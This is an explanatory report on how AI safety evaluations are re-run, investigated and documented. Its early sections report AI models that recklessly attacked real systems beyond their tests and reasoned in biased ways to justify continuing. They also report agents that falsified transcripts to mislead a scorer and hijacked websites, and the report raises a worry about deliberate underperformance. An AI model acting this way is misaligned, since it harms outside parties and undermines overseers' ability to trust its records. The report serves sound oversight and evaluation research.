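In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had told the models they were offline, so it thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

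By September, Anthropic had reached a harsher view of the same transcripts. It found two kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model continues with a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed, because it had relied on what the models wrote.

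Some of the new evidence came from reading the old transcripts more closely, and some came from resuming the old runs. To resume a run, researchers load its transcript up to a chosen step, let the model continue from there many times, and have another model grade what it does. They can edit the transcript first to see whether a particular piece of evidence changes what the model does.

This allowed Anthropic to test its July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, stronger signs of a real system should have made it stop more often. When the model was about to commit to uploading its package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations without such signs and 88% with them. Yet it continued to act outside the test environment about 45% of the time in both cases. When the tool output included an explicit statement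 that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

So the July explanation was partly right. The model responded to whether a target was real, but only when the evidence was conclusive.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the model in the run often didn't comment on whether the system was real. But this explains only a little of the gap, because the model described 72% of the results as part of a simulation. The copies also hadn't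 read the misleading prompt.

The other two models gave different results:

| Model | Anthropic's account in July | What happened in resumed runs | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Signs of a real system changed what it wrote more than what it did | Biased and reckless; the most worrying case |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised the target was real | Stopped in 5.5% of continuations from that point | Its decision to stop may have been lucky |
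| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company and carried on | Signs of a real system made no difference; notices forbidding access did | Reckless, because it didn't check whether it had permission |

The internal research model's results show the risk of drawing conclusions from one transcript. At a rate of 5.5%, the model would stop in about one of every 18 continuations, and it happened to stop in the original run. However, each continuation lasted at most ten actions, so the model might have stopped in more of them if they had run longer.

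Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company. It took some action against the target in 69% of unedited continuations, and in 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions involved reading data rather than changing it. A firmer note from the user reduced the figure to zero.

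The July explanation doesn't fit the January incident, because the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its surroundings as simulated. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried to abandon the task. A fault in the harness prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, partly because the checkpoint tried to quit, but hasn't examined it as deeply.

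### What a team needs in order to resume a run

Resuming a run takes less equipment than repeating the test, because the team doesn't need the original virtual machines. In the longer continuations, a Claude model wrote plausible outputs for the tested model's commands. But the team still needs the tested checkpoint and a complete transcript, including the model's reasoning. If Anthropic had kept only the scores, or deleted the checkpoints, it could not have tested its July explanation this way.

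When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the scaffold condenses it into a summary, and the model continues from that. Late in the Mythos 5 run, researchers asked the model at various points whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility about 40% of the time just after the second summary, but almost never just before it. To resume the run from an earlier point, a later team needs both the summaries and the full conversation that preceded each one.

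An agent's own notes can also affect its behaviour. In late July, during a UK AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic later replayed one of these incidents. When researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people, the share of replays in which it began the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says the model's progress notes had convinced it that its plan was sound.

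Anthropic found a similar effect in the earlier Mythos 5 incident. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when researchers had inserted it three turns earlier.

Resumed runs are also limited as evidence because the edited text and invented tool outputs may not resemble the original environment closely enough. The model also inherits everything it did before the chosen point, so some of the bad behaviour may only continue what came earlier. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results and couldn't check every grade by hand, so it is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

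Results from putting a newer model into an old transcript are even harder to interpret, because the model has to continue another model's actions. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which generally chose less harmful actions than the original models, although Opus 5 did worse in one transcript. Anthropic then built simulated tests from the incidents, in which each model acted from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of the main cyber scenario, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. It is therefore unclear how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic now runs these scenarios before it releases a model.

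Anthropic could not tell from the evaluation records why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, so it had to search transcripts from the model's training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no available solution. Anthropic did not find a definitive cause.

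### Letting outsiders read the transcripts

A company that searches its own records also decides what to make public. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and Reuters revealed the hijackings in early September. Independent investigators can check a company's account if they get enough material.

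OpenAI let outsiders examine its July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

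They needed three visits because the original data was incomplete. They returned in early August to clarify how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August, when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. Someone who receives transcripts and never goes back could easily keep such a mistake.

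METR's investigators faced the same problem of scale as Anthropic. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

The investigators also found that the transcripts weren't fully trustworthy. About 7% of the 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 90, contained places where an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, though the investigators saw only small-scale falsification. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task.

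Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. A search of transcripts can't fully establish this if the model can alter them. A team could compare the transcripts with network logs from a machine the model can't reach. METR argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security.

The terms of access also affect what readers learn. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators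 in future influenced some editing decisions.

One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has when it investigates US transport accidents, required by law if necessary. The objection is reasonable, because readers have to trust METR that the removals were harmless. But the terms didn't prevent serious criticism, since METR published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI.

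Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader in some respects. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's recommendations for such investigations include finding out which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

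METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 includes no report on the Anthropic incidents, but one may still exist, since the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI. METR published a study of Anthropic's research on 5 November, but it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Until METR's findings appear, the September account of the transcripts is based mainly on Anthropic's own work.

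Outsiders can check parts of it. Anthropic has published a version of the Mythos 5 transcript, and a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents correctly identified the package the model had uploaded (Hakan, 2026, *Edition 14*). Public traces like these can confirm what happened on other people's systems, but they can't show how many similar runs a company has on file.

In October Anthropic also agreed to give six METR employees regular access, similar to that of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't forbid publication and can ask for removals only in narrow categories set in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But wider access gives outsiders more copies of sensitive records, or more ways to reach them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to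 public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

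## Tests that depend on people: expert red-teaming, grading and laboratory trials

Anthropic could resume its old runs because the transcripts held almost everything the models had read and written. Many tests for biological and chemical misuse leave no such record because they depend on an expert's sense of what to ask next, a specialist's opinion of a long answer, or a beginner's laboratory skills. A later team cannot repeat such a test just by running code, even if it has every file from the original.

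### Experts who probe and experts who grade

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely to find out how much it could help someone cause harm. Suppose a virologist spends 20 hours with a new model. One answer seems evasive, so she rephrases the question and gets a better answer. She drops another topic after two questions. Afterwards she writes that the model offers "little beyond a textbook". The transcripts contain all her questions, but not why she dropped the second topic, which textbook she had in mind, or what she would have tried with another 20 hours.

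A successor could send the same questions to the next model, but this is a weak test because the virologist's follow-up questions responded to the old model's answers. If the successor hires a different virologist, the two tests differ in both the model and the expert. If the old model is still available, it would be better for one expert to test both models in the same month without knowing which is which.

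Long written answers are easier to re-examine because they don't change, but graders may apply different standards to them. If a plan for fixing a failed experiment leaves out a step, one specialist may mark it as a serious gap while another assumes any competent reader would fill it in.

Testers also define "uplift" differently. It usually means the improvement in people's performance when they have access to an AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a paper from the research organisation RAND counts any such improvement, while UK AISI's definition concerns how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. A finding of "no uplift" could therefore mean different things in different reports.

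### A trial with 153 beginners

A human uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

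The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success.

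Other results were more favourable to AI. In the group with AI help, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) includes the possibility of no benefit.

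### Repeating the trial with a newer model

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so a developer might want to repeat it with a current one. These are the main things the new team would need:

| Requirement | In the 2025 trial | What the new team has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods; hourly pay and a bonus | Whether today's beginners, who may use AI more, are comparable |
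| Training | Safety training, plus four hours on using AI models for both groups | Whether to update the AI lesson |
| Tasks and protocols | Goals without instructions; a stock list that included irrelevant materials; unlimited attempts | How to obtain the same task sheets, stock list and equipment |
| Supervision | No technical help from staff | What staff may say if someone asks whether a machine is broken |
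| AI access | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers | How to get access without classifiers; whether to add models released during the trial |
| Scoring | Mostly instrument readings compared with thresholds; assessors didn't know who had used AI | Which version of the thresholds to use |
| Analysis plan | Main measure registered in advance; plan and code public | Whether to keep a main measure that so few people achieve |

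The researchers changed several thresholds, so another team that used the original ones could report a lower success rate for a better model. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for moving on from the pipetting task because few people had passed. Before anyone submitted a DNA sample, they reduced the amount of DNA that participants had to produce. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach the original level. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve.

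The available AI models also changed during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result can't be attributed to any single model.

The new team would also need a new control group. Reusing the results of the 2025 internet group would halve the cost, but the recruits, the staff and the internet may have changed since then. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people who are supposed to work without AI can still encounter it in search engines and AI-written web pages, and may use AI tools at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in the laboratory, but four people in the internet group later reported using them occasionally. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

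Even with a new control group, 153 people would probably be too few. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The values of a and b depend on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the team accepts. Hong and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit with a one-sided test at the 5% level, which makes (a + b)² about 8.6. They expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned. If the true rate without AI is 6.6% and a newer model doubles it, the formula gives about 350 per group.

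Backfilling is also harder with people than with software. A harness can run an old model on the same task a thousand times, but someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory can't repeat the trial as a beginner. To test the 2025 models again, a team would have to recruit new participants and obtain access to those models without their classifiers.

If Hong and colleagues share the old chat logs, a cheaper option is to ask a newer model the same questions. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a later team could check whether the newer model makes the same mistakes. This would show whether one obstacle has gone, but not whether beginners would now succeed.

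Researchers disagree about whether such trials should aim for a statistical verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers tried out a test protocol, and concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The inconclusive main result of Hong and colleagues gives this view some support. However, it is hard to tell from a description alone whether a new model helps more than the last one. Counting how many people complete each small step is a reasonable compromise, and a later team could apply the same measure to the 2025 records.

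Outsiders may not get enough detail to repeat other trials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which reflects discussions among AI developers, recommends publishing who took part and how researchers analysed the results, but keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. Hong and colleagues, whose trial the Forum helped to fund, published more than the brief recommends.

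### Knowledge that documents leave out

Sociologists of science have studied why written instructions often fail. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans define tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists have not put into words and that others can gain only through social interaction.

The classic case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later at five in North America. Several of the scientists had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that learned from others did so through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

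One missing detail was the length of a wire. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laser knew to mount the capacitor close to the electrode.

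The experts couldn't have written down everything important, because they didn't always know what was important. One source laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire sustains vibrations. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

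MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. They note in a newspaper article about this research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. The Soviet case is imperfect evidence because the country, devastated by war, also had to make a huge effort to produce plutonium.

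Their interviews with American designers are more relevant to evaluation teams. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, yet insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. Gusterson (2005) describes a later stage, when the weapons laboratories could no longer run nuclear tests and had to train new scientists without them. One challenge was making sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had lain in filing cabinets.

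### How far the comparison holds

Evaluation teams also rely on details that nobody has identified. For example, METR's old scaffold had an unexplained advantage, and METR's investigators misread the agent's name at OpenAI. Both cases resemble the laser builders' experience, though neither shows that a test became impossible to repeat.

Most of an evaluator's work is easier to record than a laser builder's. A team can save the full text of a red-teamer's conversation with a model. The reasons behind the red-teamer's questions often go unrecorded only because nobody asked for them. Software can also be copied exactly, whereas one British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser and never got it to work. Laboratory trials are more like laser building, because they depend on staff who can handle cells and notice faulty equipment.

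Evaluation teams may not notice when they have lost a skill, whereas laser builders can easily tell when a laser doesn't work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, nuclear tests likewise showed how good designers' judgement was. But if an unskilled red team finds nothing dangerous, its report can look just like a skilled team's report on a safe model. One check is to give a new red team an older model with known dangerous abilities and see whether the team finds them.

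Old skills can also lose their value, because a way of phrasing questions that worked on last year's model may be useless on the next one. A successor who starts afresh may even find a danger her predecessor missed, which is good for safety but makes the two results harder to compare.

### Handing over judgement

Direct evidence is lacking on how evaluation teams can pass on judgement, so the practices below are based on experience in other fields, individual cases or simple arithmetic.

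Worked grading examples are real answers with the mark and the reason for it. Borderline answers are the most useful, because new graders rarely need help with an excellent or hopeless one. Similarly, Hong and colleagues listed the kinds of DNA differences that staff should ignore when checking participants' work. No evidence from misuse tests shows how many examples graders need. Examples from old models may not cover a new model's mistakes, so a team has to keep adding to them.

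A team can check whether a new grader agrees with the old one by having both mark the same saved answers. In this invented case, they mark 50:

| | New grader passes | New grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old grader passes** | 15 | 8 |
| **Old grader fails** | 2 | 25 |

The graders agree on 40 answers, or 80%, which sounds reassuring. But two people who passed answers at random at these graders' rates would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

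κ = (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. The bigger problem is that the old grader gives the model 46% and the new one gives it 34%. If the next model scores 40% with the new grader, the organisation could report a decline even though the model has improved. As with a replacement grader model, the new grader should first re-mark the old model's answers. With only ten disagreements, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the team would need more answers to be sure that the new grader is stricter. STREAM has criteria for reporting how people graded answers, but data are lacking on how much specialist graders differ over time in misuse tests.

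For a conclusion about risk, the record should include the evidence that mattered most, any disagreement within the team and what would have changed the team's mind. Because Anthropic's July account of its hacking incidents gave reasons, the company could later find the weak reason. Predictions are also worth recording before a test. For the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A later team can see that both were far too high and plan accordingly. These cases show that written reasons help people find mistakes, but not that they help a later team reach better conclusions.

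The best evidence for overlapping staff comes from Collins's study of lasers, in which four of the 12 main transfers of knowledge he mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. An evaluation team could have the outgoing and incoming experts test one model together, then discuss why each asked what they did. This takes time from the experts, who have the least to spare. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and appearances had halted his development programme for a year. Overlap can also pass on mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that the laser's electrodes needed precise machining.

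A trial re-run shows what the written record lacks. Someone who wasn't involved tries to repeat the test from the files alone and writes down every question before asking the original team. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat experiments, found that the work forces them to think about what counts as the same experiment and about the role of skill and experience. The study did not measure whether their records improve. One American group had an unusually detailed article on building a TEA laser, including part numbers, but still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

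Repeating an eight-week trial to check the paperwork would cost too much, but a newcomer could run one task with a few volunteers. They should do this while the original staff are still there to answer questions. A small run wouldn't reveal every problem. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and still greatly underestimated the difficulty of the full set of tasks.

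## What system cards leave out about test setups

Someone new at the organisation that ran a test can read its logs and question its staff, but outsiders usually have only the system card. Developers write system cards mainly for readers who want to know whether a model is safe to release, so a card can be long and candid and still omit details needed to rerun a test.

In 2025 eight researchers proposed a standard for these reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, but not expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It concerns how clearly a developer describes a test, so a poor test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it well enough.

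### Six groups of criteria

The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria:

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, which scores would suggest or rule out that danger, and one example question with an answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are and of what type, where the marking criteria came from, and how people or a model did the marking |
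| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did, or why a human comparison made no sense and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results, and disagreements |

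Someone who wants to re-run a test mostly needs the details of construction, elicitation and performance. The interpretation criteria become useful if a score changes later. Suppose a team corrects a scoring error and an old result drops by ten points. The team can tell whether the developer's conclusion still holds if the developer stated what evidence would have changed it.

The checklist has no separate item for the version of the task or the harness. Under one of the scoring criteria, developers should point out any departure from a benchmark's standard method, which partly fills this gap. But a developer could describe its method well in two successive cards and still leave readers unsure whether the questions had changed in between. STREAM also acknowledges that even a very detailed card may not allow others to replicate every result, since the model version, the scaffold or the test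 may be private.

### Three cards from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, used it to assess the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose one public report per company, each on a model then at the frontier, from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. They excluded companies that had published no card or too little detail, so their sample represents the better end of reporting practice. All three cards came out before STREAM, so a low rating isn't evidence that a company ignored it.

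For most tests, two analysts worked independently. Each looked for the required details, noted the supporting passages, and rated every applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Because time was short, only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini card. All three researchers then discussed every rating and settled disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. If a company had withheld a detail for security reasons, they accepted an outside party's assurance in its place.

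| System card | Criteria at least partly met | A detail it included | A detail it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (16 April 2025) | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions | How OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers | Confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Anthropic Claude 4 (22 May 2025) | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Score thresholds for individual tests | An example from a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons |
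| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June 2025) | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Human experts' scores |

The totals in the table vary because some criteria are alternatives. This is probably also why the paper counts 28 criteria in the standard but only 23 in its summary, a difference that Reed and colleagues don't explain. A test that needs grading has either human graders or a grader model, with three criteria for each. Every test also has either a human baseline, with three criteria, or a substitute, with two. At most 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria can therefore apply to one test, or 22 if it has no human baseline. A multiple-choice test that needs no grader has 20 criteria with a human baseline and 19 without one. These are the four totals in the table. Leaving out the five interpretation criteria would also give 23, but the summary includes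 at least one of them.

Reed and colleagues also combined the three cards into a composite, taking the best treatment of each criterion. Even this composite fully satisfied only 8 of the 23 criteria and partly satisfied another 8. The companies could have fixed some omissions by copying each other or by looking up a number in a benchmark's paper.

No card met the other seven criteria. One requires an example question, without which readers can't tell whether a model had to recall facts or plan in Anthropic's bioweapons test. Another requires full details of elicitation, and a third requires the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, which helps, but readers still can't tell how several results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

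A published baseline can also mislead if its setup differs from that of the model's test. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But the experts had answered a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test than the model had, so that comparison favors the model.

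### The same virology test in two formats

The harder version is also the one that separated o3 from o1 when SecureBio tested them again:

| Answer format | o1 | o3 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct option | 59% | 59% | None |
| Select every correct option | 35% | 44% | 9 percentage points |

OpenAI published only the first row. A successor with only that row would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at finding faults in virology experiments. She might then decide that the safeguards designed for o1 were still sufficient, or that virology needed less frequent testing because progress had stalled.

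She could make the opposite mistake a year later if she adopts the harder format and the next model scores 50%. That would look like a nine-point decline from the published 59%, but it would be a six-point improvement on o3's 44% in the same format.

OpenAI disclosed in its system card that the test was single-answer multiple choice, but didn't explain how this format might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out.

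Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, so that better models no longer score higher on it. Chance could also hide a real difference. If the test had 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of 59% would be about seven percentage points, so the scores could easily fail to show a modest gain. Readers need the number of questions and runs to judge how likely this is.

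The harder format also distorts scores, because a model gets no credit unless it judges every option correctly. Suppose each question had five options and a model judged each one independently. A model that judged about 81% of options correctly would score 35% (0.81⁵), while one that judged about 85% correctly would score 44% (0.85⁵). A four-point improvement in judging individual options could therefore produce the nine-point gain. Real options aren't independent, but the example shows why neither format directly measures how much more a model knows.

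OpenAI has since adopted a multiple-response format for at least one model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". A later team should not put scores from this test in the same series as o3's 59%.

### Test details in 2026 reports

The models in that comparison are long out of date, and newer documents disclose some details that the 2025 cards lacked. OpenAI released its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's descriptions of several new biology tests. Outside testers have also published accounts, including SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2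 Astra on a cyber range called Zero Energy. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains which versions of the model the company tested.

The table takes six things a team needs for a re-run and gives a recent example of each:

| Needed for a re-run | Example from 2026 | What a later team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6: for many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reported whichever snapshot scored highest | Which snapshot produced each score |
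| Safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, biology: SecureBio tested variants with different safeguards switched off | The date and exact configuration |
| Elicitation | Claude Opus 4.6, AI research: an experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's result on one test | Which scaffold produced the main score |
| Number of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber: 12 successes in 12 runs of Zero Energy | How the testers counted interrupted runs |
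| Grader | GPT-6.2 Astra, biology: in EUREKA-Bench, OpenAI measures the accuracy of a model's predictions and grades the novelty of its method separately | Who or what graded novelty |
| Task version | GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber: UK AISI plans a corrected version of Zero Energy | Where in the network the model started |

Some snapshots, or checkpoints, of Opus 4.6 did better on biology tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic combined all their scores in its final assessment. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but the combined result may not describe any single model.

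Picking the best snapshot also raises scores by chance. If five equally capable snapshots each have a 50% chance of success on every item of a 40-item test, the best of the five will score about 59% on average. A successor who re-runs only the released model should expect about 50%, and she could mistake the difference for a fault in her set-up. If the next model's score is the best of ten snapshots, part of any rise may come from the larger number of snapshots.

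SecureBio's work shows that even the checkpoint doesn't fully identify what a team tested. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, another also lacked the biological safeguards in the model itself, and others had all the safeguards that customers get. An early variant without classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A later team that looked up "GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off" could find either result.

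Later teams need disclosures like the one UK AISI made about Zero Energy, a range that simulates an attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a configuration mistake had given both Astra models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no login credentials.

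The next version of Zero Energy will isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A future model that fails from the outside may be just as capable as one that passed the current version. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same head start, part of the gap between the generations comes from the mistake. A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still complete 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time.

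Some tests will go out of date even if a developer describes them perfectly. For Bio-Probe, one of the GPT-6.2 biology tests that Turner quotes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Once the academics publish, later models may learn the results in training, which would make the test easier even if the code were identical. A successor would need to know which results were still unpublished when her model's training data ended.

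A small fall in scores is hard to interpret without these details. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may be underperforming on purpose. SecureBio's own benchmarks also showed mixed changes from earlier models. Different questions, stricter grading or more refusals would explain a decline more simply, but readers can rule these out only if they know both the old and the new set-up.

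Checking claims of progress also requires details of the test setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, states that the model matches or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber test it reports. To check this later, a team has to know whether the older models' scores came from new runs or from earlier cards, and whether all the models had the same limits. Each new release adds another such comparison, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from 9 November.

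Cards can also be wrong about a setup. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after issuing it. The card had said that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, at "max" effort, but the correct setting was "high". Some figures had also named the wrong model. Vending-Bench is unrelated to weapons, but the same error in a biology test would lead a successor to use the wrong setting. She should therefore save the latest edition of a card and its changelog, and note the edition's date wherever she cites a score.

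### A count across 635 benchmarks

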